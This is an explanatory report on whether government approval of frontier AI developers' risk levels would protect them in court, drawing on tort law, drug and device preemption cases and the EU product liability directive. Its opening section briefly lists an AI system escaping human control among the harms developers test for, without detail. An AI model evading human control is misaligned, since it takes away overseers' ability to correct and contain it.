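# Government Approval of AI Risk Levels: Liability Protection, Regulatory Capture and the Incentive to Reduce Risk

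## What does it mean for a government to approve a developer's level of risk?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to decide how much danger a model may pose before they hold it back. The dangers include large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and an AI system escaping human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a safety framework that lists the dangers the company tests for, the level it considers too high and what it will do at that level. A company's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it has decided to accept, expressed in words or as a number. Ratification means any official act by which a government accepts, approves or certifies a tolerance that a developer proposed.

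Governments have so far mostly asked developers for risk documents without judging whether the level of risk in them is acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a transparency law for frontier AI, leaves developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Britain has no statute on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, with missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds at the top.

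### How a developer sets its own limit

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fair example. The company first chooses which capabilities to track, including those in biology and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Staff then test each new model and record in one report whether it has crossed a threshold. A second report covers the safeguards and how OpenAI verifies them. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, an internal advisory group reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to OpenAI's leaders whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".

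The resulting tolerance is expressed in words rather than numbers. Safeguards against misuse should "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard that the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised as vague because outsiders cannot tell how much assurance would suffice. OpenAI can also change its threshold, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would never release an unsafe model, but the evidence showed that each firm applies its own thresholds and judges its own compliance.

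### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a developer might have to add them once a model can guide someone towards a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was an early paper to explain the difference. In its example of a risk threshold, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

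Risk depends on a model's capability, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared, so the same capability can carry different risks in different years. Developers still rely on capability thresholds because they can test what a model does far more reliably than they can estimate how many deaths it might cause. (OpenAI's 2023 framework used the name "risk thresholds" for capability levels.) Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is an even cruder proxy for risk. The EU AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which Koessler and colleagues think is nearly the only thing it should be used for.

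An official can approve a capability threshold and the safeguards it triggers without stating how much harm the public should expect once those safeguards are in place, but approving a risk threshold requires the official to state that amount.

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank CFG, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Koessler and colleagues give figures for two of these industries. US aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability no higher than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries apply the ALARP rule ("as low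 as reasonably practicable"), which requires the operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next step is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Using one of these numbers for AI would be hard to defend. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on industry and country. The range partly reflects different values. For example, the Dutch nuclear regulator is especially averse to large accidents, so it requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times less likely. At a session that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the OECD held during the AI Action Summit, some experts doubted that the approach used for nuclear power and aviation would work for AI, which has little accident history and no single use. Others replied that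 nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the published account of the session, includes a warning that a precise probability can hide value judgments.

### The arguments for and against a stated level

Koessler and colleagues offered five arguments in favour of risk thresholds. A risk threshold directly addresses harm to the public, whereas a capability threshold may guard against an ability that turns out to be harmless. Common units let a company compare cyber risk with biological risk and spend its safety budget consistently, though they concede that risk estimates alone would achieve this. A threshold makes it harder for a company to commission a risk estimate and then ignore it. If the company sets the threshold beforehand, it cannot wait to see the estimate before deciding what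 is acceptable. Finally, a regulator who sets only the level of risk leaves companies free to find better safeguards instead of locking in current methods.

Their main argument against a risk limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and companies know the models while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Many people also object that AI, like electricity, has too many consequences for its maker to foresee or prevent. The three answer that the same difficulty arises in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, which handles it by limiting which causes count. A limit also rewards low estimates, and the uncertainty gives a company plenty of room to produce one. Lastly, somebody has to decide what a life is worth and how much weight future generations get. They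 reply that developers already make those choices, without stating them, each time they release a model.

Setting the risk threshold in advance deals with the temptation to move it, but strengthens the temptation to understate the risk, which needs a different remedy. An approved threshold therefore gives little protection if the company estimates its own risk, and Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators might have to produce their own estimates.

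An approval would also have to specify what the approved level of risk covers. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapons project that takes several years. It is also unclear whether the baseline should include rival models. If it does, each developer can justify behaving recklessly by saying that its competitors will do the same.

They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to let risk thresholds inform decisions without dictating them. They thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, because the harm would fall on outsiders whom companies have no strong incentive to protect.

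### Who should set the level

Specialists are less sure that governments should do it alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
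|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

Letting companies set thresholds alone received the lowest score in the survey. The option closest to government approval of a developer's risk level is for governments and companies to set thresholds jointly. The questionnaire's example was governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds. Respondents had no collective view on this option. They agreed far more firmly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (+1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (+1.44). They preferred that accredited third parties (+1.28) check whether a model exceeds a threshold, rather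 than state bodies (+0.89) or the companies themselves (+0.79).

These scores deserve some caution because Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds suit AI at all, and they acknowledge that the questions may have made thresholds look desirable. Two years later, the Commons committee concluded more firmly that decisions about what risk society should accept must rest with Government, accountable to Parliament. The two positions are closer than they look, since a minister can decide after hearing a panel, but they differ on who is to blame for a badly set threshold.

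### The legal terms

In a negligence suit, the injured person has to show that the defendant caused the harm by taking less care than a reasonable actor in the same position would have. Official standards are important evidence of how much care was reasonable. Strict liability does not depend on how much care the defendant took. For example, a firm that blasts rock near houses usually has to pay for the damage however careful its crew was. An approved risk level is therefore much more useful to a defendant in a negligence suit than in a strict liability one.

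Ex ante regulation applies before any harm has happened, through licences, tests and limits. Ex post liability applies afterwards, when a court orders compensation, and it deters companies because they expect to have to pay. A country can have both, and ex ante approval may leave a developer's ex post liability unchanged.

A floor is a minimum standard that other law can exceed, whether through a stricter state statute or a jury's verdict. A ceiling is a standard that nobody can require a developer to exceed. The same number can be either, depending on the wording of the statute or how a court reads it.

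### Six forms of official involvement

The weakest step a government can take is to receive the framework. Receipt implies no view on the level of risk, so a developer that is sued can show only that it filed. Filing can still expose the company, because an authority may be able to enforce a public promise. For example, leading AI companies made a voluntary commitment with the White House to internal controls and outside audits. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could step in if a lab broke that commitment.

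Review means that officials read the framework or test the model and give an opinion. AISI does the testing in Britain, and the Commons committee stressed that it is not a regulator, since its voluntary arrangements do not guarantee action when its assessment differs from a company's. Review alone does not change anyone's legal rights, but it leaves a record, and a company that ignored an official warning will struggle to convince a court that it took care.

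When an agency accepts a developer's framework, it judges the framework adequate and signals that it does not intend to act against the developer for following it. Unless a statute provides otherwise, acceptance does not settle whether the developer is liable to someone the model later injures. The EU's code of practice, which AI companies can sign and then use to show compliance with the AI Act, is somewhat similar.

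A government can also delegate the decision by licensing a private assessor, called an independent verification organization (IVO), to certify developers. The licensing statute determines the certificate's legal effect. It may provide a safe harbor, meaning reduced or no liability for developers who meet stated conditions, or it may give the certificate no legal effect. Audits under the White House commitment are not this kind of approval, because the labs choose their own auditors and no official licenses those auditors.

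Approving a numerical risk level goes further, because the government accepts a stated likelihood of a stated harm from a particular developer. In a licensing system, it becomes unlawful to release a model whose risk exceeds that number. Permission to release a model does not by itself remove the company's liability for harm the model causes, but the company can use it to support a regulatory compliance defence, the argument that meeting the government's standard should defeat or weaken a claim.

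The strongest form of approval is a rule that sets a numerical risk limit for every firm. The US Federal Aviation Administration has such a rule for rocket launches. It used to cap the risk from debris, toxic release and blast separately, at 30 in a million each, but in 2016 it replaced these caps with a combined limit of one in 10,000. A firm that exceeds such a limit breaks the law, and in many US states a claimant can use the breach to prove negligence. A federal rule may also override state law, which lawyers call preemption.

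A law can set a risk threshold without approving the risks below it. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic in 2026, that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. The figures measure severity, and the bill uses the word "imminent" instead of a probability. These thresholds set the point at which the government may intervene, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, contains a similar power. Officials could not block a model below that point under Anthropic's bill, but that does not mean they have judged it acceptable.

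### Three charges and a reply

Critics of ratification mainly fear that it would protect developers from liability. After a disaster, the developer would cite the approval in court, and the people it harmed would bear a loss that the government had in effect accepted on their behalf.

The regulatory capture objection is that the rules would come to serve the industry, because developers have most of the expertise and would propose the risk level themselves. Anthropic's draft already attracts this criticism. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall below the threshold for intervention, and The News International notes that Anthropic would be subject to the rules it drafted. However, The News International also says the clause resembles SB 53, so the threshold is not unique to Anthropic's draft.

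Risk reduction may stall once a company reaches the approved level, because it has no reason to spend money on going below it. Other industries address this with a duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but this rule is vaguer.

Supporters point out that developers now set their own risk limits privately, in words rather than numbers, and can revise them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal for government-set hazard levels, argues that without common standards regulators cannot set requirements and courts face greater uncertainty in deciding liability. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of its report, the Commons committee holds that the public has a right to know who chose a limit and why, how to contest it, and who must respond when a company exceeds it. On this view, a phrase like "sufficiently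 minimize" already protects a developer quite well, because an injured person cannot point to a definite limit that the company exceeded.

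## Does meeting an approved standard protect a company in court?

A definite limit would help an injured person if the developer had exceeded it, and would help the developer, though less, if it had not. In American courts, a company that breaks a safety rule is usually found to have taken too little care. Following the rule counts as evidence in the company's favor, but a jury may still decide that it should have done more.

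The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises judge-made law in its Restatements, which are not binding but which courts often follow. Under section 288C of the second Restatement of Torts (1965), a company that complies with a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Under section 4 of the Restatement on products liability (1998), a court can likewise find a product defective even if it complies with safety regulations. The rule for breaches is stricter. Under the third Restatement of Torts (2010), anyone who violates a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se.

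Negligence per se would be hard to use against an AI developer. If a law capped the risk of mass-casualty attacks, the victim of such an attack could rely on a breach of the cap, but someone who lost their savings to an AI-written scam probably could not. Reasonable care in trying to comply is a recognised excuse, and a developer that had underestimated its risk would probably plead it. A breach would also be hard to prove. If the approved limit is one disaster in 1,000 years and a disaster happens in the second year, the developer may have exceeded the limit or may have been unlucky.

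### Why compliance counts for less than a breach

The usual explanation is that most safety rules are only minimum standards. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces this idea to an 1892 Supreme Court case, Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives. The railway had taken the precautions a statute required at a crossing. The court held that a jury could still consider whether this crossing needed more, because neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what ordinary care would require at every crossing.

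Geistfeld explains the logic with a formula that courts use to judge precautions. A company should take a precaution if its burden, B, is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent, PL (the probability of an injury multiplied by the loss). A regulation may address only one risk, PL1, while the company's duty in tort also covers a second, PL2. Even if the regulator was right to require only a modest precaution against the first risk, a court can find that a more expensive one was justified because B < PL1 + PL2. For example, an agency might approve a model's biological risk without examining its cyber risk. If hackers then used the model to attack a hospital, the approval would be weak evidence that the company had taken reasonable precautions against cyberattacks.

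Breaking the rule is different from following it, because a precaution worth taking against one risk is also worth taking against two, so a company that omits it has taken too little care.

Compliance can still be a complete defence. If regulators examined every relevant risk and rejected a particular safeguard because it cost more than the harm it would prevent, a claimant who blames the company for omitting that safeguard is asking the court to overrule the agency on the same question. Geistfeld argues that the court should defer to the agency. Under the products Restatement, judges may do so when the standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case and came out of a full, fair and thorough process. The defence weakens if somebody invents a new safeguard, the rejected one becomes cheaper or new dangers come to light.

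Approval of a numerical risk level would often fail these tests. An agency that accepts a one in 1,000 chance of disaster has judged the total risk tolerable, but it may not have considered any particular safeguard. A developer would be better protected if agency records showed that officials had considered the safeguard and rejected it. The developer would also need to renew the approval often, because people keep finding new ways to misuse models and to prevent misuse.

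Critics have long considered the ordinary rule unfair to companies that obey the law. In 1991 a study for the American Law Institute argued that regulators have more expertise than juries and can look beyond a single case, so courts that second-guess them may discourage valuable products. Geistfeld replies that a company can still prove that the agency settled the safety question, and that courts have good reason to require that proof. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), often described as the strongest case for a compliance defence. In 2007 an FDA subcommittee reported that the agency had "serious scientific deficiencies" and could not meet its responsibilities. An agency that had just begun to approve AI risk levels would have a much shorter record than the FDA, and courts would have even less reason to presume its approvals covered everything.

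A company may also know about a danger, and a cheap remedy for it, before regulators act. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) is the best-known example. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford had crash-tested the design against a proposed federal standard that would have required cars to survive a 20-mile-per-hour impact without significant fuel leakage. The design failed at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour, roughly the speed of this crash. The court found substantial evidence that Ford's managers knew the test results and went ahead with the design anyway.

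The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal judges upheld that amount. The case did not test a compliance defence, because the federal standard was still only a proposal, but it shows why judges are reluctant to leave safety to regulators alone. Ford complained that the award far exceeded the maximum federal penalty, which was $1,000 per vehicle and $800,000 for a related series of offences. The judges answered that punitive damages had to be large because those penalties were so small. They also observed that a manufacturer might find it more profitable to pay compensation than to fix the defect.

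Under the vehicle safety chapter of the U.S. Code, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Lawyers call this a savings clause because it preserves people's existing rights to sue. An AI statute with a similar clause would leave developers open to negligence suits even after the government approved their risk levels, although federal law can sometimes preempt a particular suit despite such a clause.

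In some states a developer might not be able to tell the jury about its approval. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) ruled that evidence of compliance with government or industry standards is inadmissible in strict product liability cases. The judges in Grimshaw similarly held industry custom irrelevant to strict liability. Wittlin notes in *Evidence of Compliance* that excluding compliance evidence is a minority position, and that courts have traditionally admitted it without treating it as decisive. These rulings would affect an AI developer only if the court treated its model as a product.

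### State laws that give approval more weight

Some state legislatures have shifted the burden of proof to the claimant. In Colorado, Geistfeld notes, a court presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with a federal or state safety rule. The claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the rule did not settle whether the product was safe. This is the same question as under the ordinary rule, but the claimant loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

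Michigan went much further with a 1995 statute that protected drug companies from product liability suits. Secrest Wardle's *Michigan Drug Immunity Repeal Gives Shot in the Arm to Plaintiffs’ Bar* (2023), a law firm's account, lists four conditions for this protection: the FDA had approved the drug, the FDA had not withdrawn the approval, the company had not obtained it by fraud, and the drug and its label complied with it. JD Supra's *Michigan repeals pharma immunity* reports that Michigan courts dismissed several high-stakes cases under the statute. Residents who sued in other states usually fared no better, because the courts there had to apply Michigan law. According to testimony in the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*, the immunity also kept residents and the state's attorney general out of national suits against drug companies.

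In Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories (2004), a federal appeals court held that claimants could rely on the fraud condition only if federal authorities had themselves found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed two years later. An AI law with a similar exception would have to specify whether an injured person can prove in court that a developer misled the agency, or whether the agency must first find that it was misled.

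Broaddus (2023) counts at least 19 bills to amend or rescind the immunity between 1999 and 2021, but a repeal did not pass until 2023, by 30 votes to 8 in the Senate and 79 to 30 in the House. Gander Newsroom's *Whitmer signs law making it easier to sue drug companies* (2023) reported that it would take effect the following February. Bowman and Brooke's *Michigan drug maker immunity* explains that the repeal covers only claims that arise after it, so it did not help the many people whose claims the immunity had already barred. Drug companies also kept some protection. JD Supra notes that Michigan still has a rebuttable presumption of non-liability and limits on damages for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering.

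Other states restrict only punitive damages. New Jersey, Ohio and Oregon generally bar them for FDA-approved drugs, unless the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information that the agency required. This can greatly reduce what a manufacturer has to pay. In Grimshaw, the punitive award exceeded the compensation even after the judge cut it by 97%.

### Government contractors and anti-terrorism products

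Companies that build equipment for the government have a separate defence, which the Supreme Court set out in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers it knew of and the government did not. The court reasoned that officials who choose military equipment have to balance safety against combat effectiveness, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government.

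An approved risk level would not normally satisfy the first condition, because it gives a number for the chance of disaster and does not specify a design. A developer that releases a model to the public is also not carrying out the government's design decisions. A model built for the armed forces to detailed specifications would be much closer to the helicopter in Boyle.

Congress extended the government contractor defence to private sales in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which it passed after the September 11 attacks to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products. The Department of Homeland Security can certify a product after reviewing its design and concluding that it is safe and will perform as intended. If a terrorist attack leads to a lawsuit, the court presumes that the defence applies, even if the buyer was a private business. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by showing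 that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department. The department can also grant a lesser approval, called designation, which rules out punitive damages and caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry.

The SAFETY Act comes closer than any other existing American scheme to what critics of ratification fear, because a government decision made before the accident largely determines who pays for it. But the Department of Homeland Security examines a particular product, not just a claimed level of risk. The Act's insurance requirement also leaves some money for victims, unlike Michigan's immunity.

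### The European rule

In the EU, by contrast, product liability is strict. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, but only for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The new law covers software. According to the recitals, printed with the adopted text as the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this includes AI systems, and courts should treat their providers as manufacturers. A substantial software update counts as a new product, so a model released before that date could come under the new rules later.

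Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect, which the company can try to rebut. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, the claimant does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics to establish that difficulty.

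Compliance helps the company much less. The company escapes liability only if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The recitals narrow this exemption further by requiring compliance to be "precisely the reason" for the defect. A developer could use the exemption if a law forced it to build in the feature that caused the harm, but not merely because a government had approved its level of risk, since a law that permits a risk does not require anyone to take it. Courts do consider safety requirements when they decide what people can expect of a product, so an approval might still have some influence on that decision.

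Frontier developers may benefit more from a separate exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict or remove it. Member states cannot use national law to limit or exclude a company's liability under the directive, so none could copy Michigan's immunity for these claims.

The directive has large gaps in its coverage of the disasters that concern AI regulators. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data, so a company whose systems fail in a cyberattack has to rely on other law. Lawmakers also stated that information is not a product. A developer might therefore argue that a dangerous answer from its model is information, while the claimant would argue that the software behaved unsafely.

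### A billion-dollar accident at the approved level

Suppose a government approves the release of a model with a one in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a $1 billion disaster. The developer's engineers suggest a monitoring tool to detect coordinated misuse, which would cost $100,000 a year and halve the risk. Managers leave it out because the model is already at the approved level. Hackers then use the model to disable the safety controls at a chemical plant. A fire destroys the plant and hundreds of homes, injures many residents and causes $1 billion of damage. Assume that the developer estimated its risk honestly, that the tool would have caught the hackers and that the court makes the developer pay for the whole loss. In a real case, the claimants might struggle to prove that the tool would have worked.

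Halving the risk would have prevented an average of $500,000 of harm a year, five times the cost of the tool. The developer should have installed it, according to Geistfeld's formula.

If approval is only evidence of care, the claimants probably win. The developer can tell the jury that the government accepted its risk level, but the claimants can show that the engineers suggested the tool and how much it would have cost. The developer's best reply would be that officials had considered the tool and rejected it, but the rejection would have been hard to justify with these figures.

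With a rebuttable presumption, the claimants could still win, but they would depend much more on the engineers' suggestion. They would have to obtain it from the developer during the lawsuit, and they would probably lose if nobody had written it down. The developer could also settle for less, because both sides would know that the claimants had a weaker case.

With a full defence, the developer wins, perhaps before the claimants have seen any internal documents. The claimants could win only if the law made an exception for fraud and the developer had, for example, falsely told officials that no cheaper safeguard existed. A rule that barred only punitive damages would leave the claimants with their $1 billion in compensation.

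The legal rule also affects the managers' original decision. The table compares the tool's cost with the damages it would save the developer in an average year. The claimants' chances of winning are invented for illustration.

| Effect of approval | Claimants' chance of winning | Damages the tool saves per year | Worth buying at $100,000? | Worth buying at $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | 80% | $400,000 | Yes | Yes |
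| Rebuttable presumption | 50% | $250,000 | Yes | No |
| Full defence | 0% | $0 | No | No |

Even a fairly strong presumption leaves the developer with a reason to buy the cheap tool, which pays for itself as long as the claimants' chance of winning is above 20%. But the presumption means the $300,000 tool no longer saves the developer money, even though it is still worth having for the public. Under a full defence, the risk of lawsuits gives the developer no financial reason to buy either tool.

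Under the new EU directive, the residents would have a good chance of winning despite the approval. The compliance exemption would not apply, because no law had required the developer to leave the tool out. The hackers' involvement would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive rules out a reduction when a third party also contributed to the damage. The residents would still have to prove that the model was defective, and they could not use the presumption that follows from breaking a mandatory rule, because the developer had broken none. The plant's owner could not claim under the directive at all, so much of the $1 billion might fall outside it.

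## When does federal approval block state lawsuits altogether?

The residents in the chemical plant example could sue because state tort law gave them a claim, and the government's approval affected only how strong that claim was. But federal law can override state law and remove the claim itself. This power, called preemption, comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution.

Federal law can preempt state law in three ways. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that lists the state rules it displaces. Even without such a clause, a court can find conflict preemption if a company cannot obey both laws at once or if the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose. In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, with nuclear power plant safety as the usual example. Federal AI law covers far too little for field preemption,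 so a developer would have to rely on an express clause or a conflict.

Preemption protects a company much better than a compliance defence. A jury that hears a compliance defence can weigh the approval against other evidence, including the engineers' suggestion, which the developer ignored. A judge decides whether a claim is preempted, however careless the company was, and can dismiss the case before the claimants have seen any internal documents. Courts can even overturn a jury's verdict because of preemption. A state legislature also cannot repeal federal preemption, whereas Michigan's repealed the state's immunity for drug companies.

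### A catheter and a nausea drug

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, and he needed an emergency bypass. His doctor had inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, although the label set a maximum of eight and advised against using the catheter in arteries like his. Riegel sued the manufacturer under New York law. The U.S. Supreme Court ended most of the suit in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), by eight votes to one.

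The court relied on a clause in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Under it, states may not impose "any requirement" on the safety of a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The justices read "requirement" to include the ordinary duties that juries enforce in negligence and strict liability suits.

The court then had to decide whether federal regulators had imposed any requirements on this catheter. The FDA had approved its design, manufacture and label under a procedure that took officials an average of 1,200 hours per application, and the manufacturer could not then make any change that affected safety without the agency's permission. Most devices skip this procedure because their manufacturers can show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices by that route and gave full approval to 32. In Medtronic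 v. Lohr (1996) the court had let people sue over a device authorised by the shorter route, because officials had checked its similarity to an older device instead of its safety.

Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, also explained why Congress might distrust juries. A jury sees the patient injured by a riskier design but not the patients the design saved, because they are not in court. An AI developer could make the same argument about the people who benefit from a powerful model.

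Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant only to stop states from running their own approval systems, as California did. She found no sign that it wanted to take away the only compensation available to injured patients. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because the words of the clause went further than its drafters had expected. An AI bill could likewise block lawsuits even if its sponsors were thinking mainly about restraining state regulators.

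The ruling still allows one kind of state lawsuit. A state can let people sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal rules, because such a "parallel" claim adds nothing to what federal law already requires.

A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a suit over another FDA-approved product and upheld the judgment for the patient. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein and some of it reached an artery. A drip would have almost eliminated this danger. The label warned of gangrene but not of the particular risk of direct injection. The trial judge gave the usual instruction that compliance with FDA rules was only evidence, and the Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

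The preemption clause for medical devices did not cover drugs, so the manufacturer, Wyeth, had to show that state law conflicted with federal law. It argued that it could not have changed an approved label. But FDA rules allowed a manufacturer to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, and there was no evidence that the agency would have rejected the change.

Wyeth also argued that lawsuits obstructed the FDA's work. The agency agreed, and had written in the preamble to a 2006 regulation that suits like Levine's threatened its role. The court gave the preamble little weight. A regulation with the force of law can preempt state law, but the preamble stated only the agency's opinion. The FDA had not invited comments on it, and had reversed its longstanding view without a reasoned explanation. The trial judge had also found that FDA officials paid only passing attention to direct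 injection, despite at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s.

Justice Breyer added that the FDA could write regulations that do preempt lawsuits, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but objected to judges striking down state law on the basis of federal purposes that appear nowhere in a statute.

### Airbags and seat belts

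Two cases about cars show when an agency's decision not to require a safeguard blocks a suit. Both involved the savings clause in federal vehicle law, which preserves people's right to sue.

In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court blocked, by five votes to four, a suit by Alexis Geier, who had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. She argued that a careful manufacturer would have installed one. The federal standard required automatic restraints in only a fraction of new cars at first, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other types. The majority held that the savings clause made the express preemption clause inapplicable but did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. The Department of Transportation had sought a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly to compare them and partly to win over a sceptical public. A state rule requiring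 an airbag in every car would have defeated that plan.

The facts of Williamson v. Mazda (2011) looked similar, but the court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. Federal rules let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat, and her family argued that Mazda should have chosen the safer lap-and-shoulder belt. Regulators had left the choice open mainly because they thought shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit, not because they wanted variety for its own sake. The justices reasoned that if a judgment about cost were enough to block lawsuits, almost every federal minimum would become a maximum.

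A company can still use such a rejection as evidence of care, but after Williamson the rejection does not usually stop the case from reaching a jury.

### The Roundup decision

The most recent of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026, the justices reversed the judgment 7–2.

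Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve each label, and must first conclude that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. The manufacturer must use that label until the agency approves or orders a change. From 1991 on, the EPA repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. It reviewed the question again after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, and reached the same conclusion. A federal appeals court vacated one of the EPA's decisions on glyphosate in 2022, but the label stayed the same.

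Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion treated the approved label as a federal requirement and called Riegel "dispositive". He distinguished Bates v. Dow Agrosciences (2005), which let farmers sue over a pesticide that stunted their crops. The EPA did not assess whether pesticides worked as advertised, so its approval did not settle that question. The majority stressed that Monsanto was relying on a specific decision that no cancer warning was needed, not just on registration.

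Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. Under the pesticide statute, registration is only "prima facie evidence", or rebuttable evidence, that a label is lawful. She pointed out that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label and soon afterwards penalised Monsanto because the label failed to warn that the product could leak. In her view, Missouri's duty to warn matched the federal duty, so federal law did not block it. She also thought that lawsuits encourage manufacturers to look for dangers that regulators have missed, and that the majority had left Durnell without a remedy.

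Before the ruling, experts thought a win for Monsanto could greatly reduce its liability in tens of thousands of cases, as KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reported. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* describes the ruling more cautiously, saying that the law bars these claims "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk".

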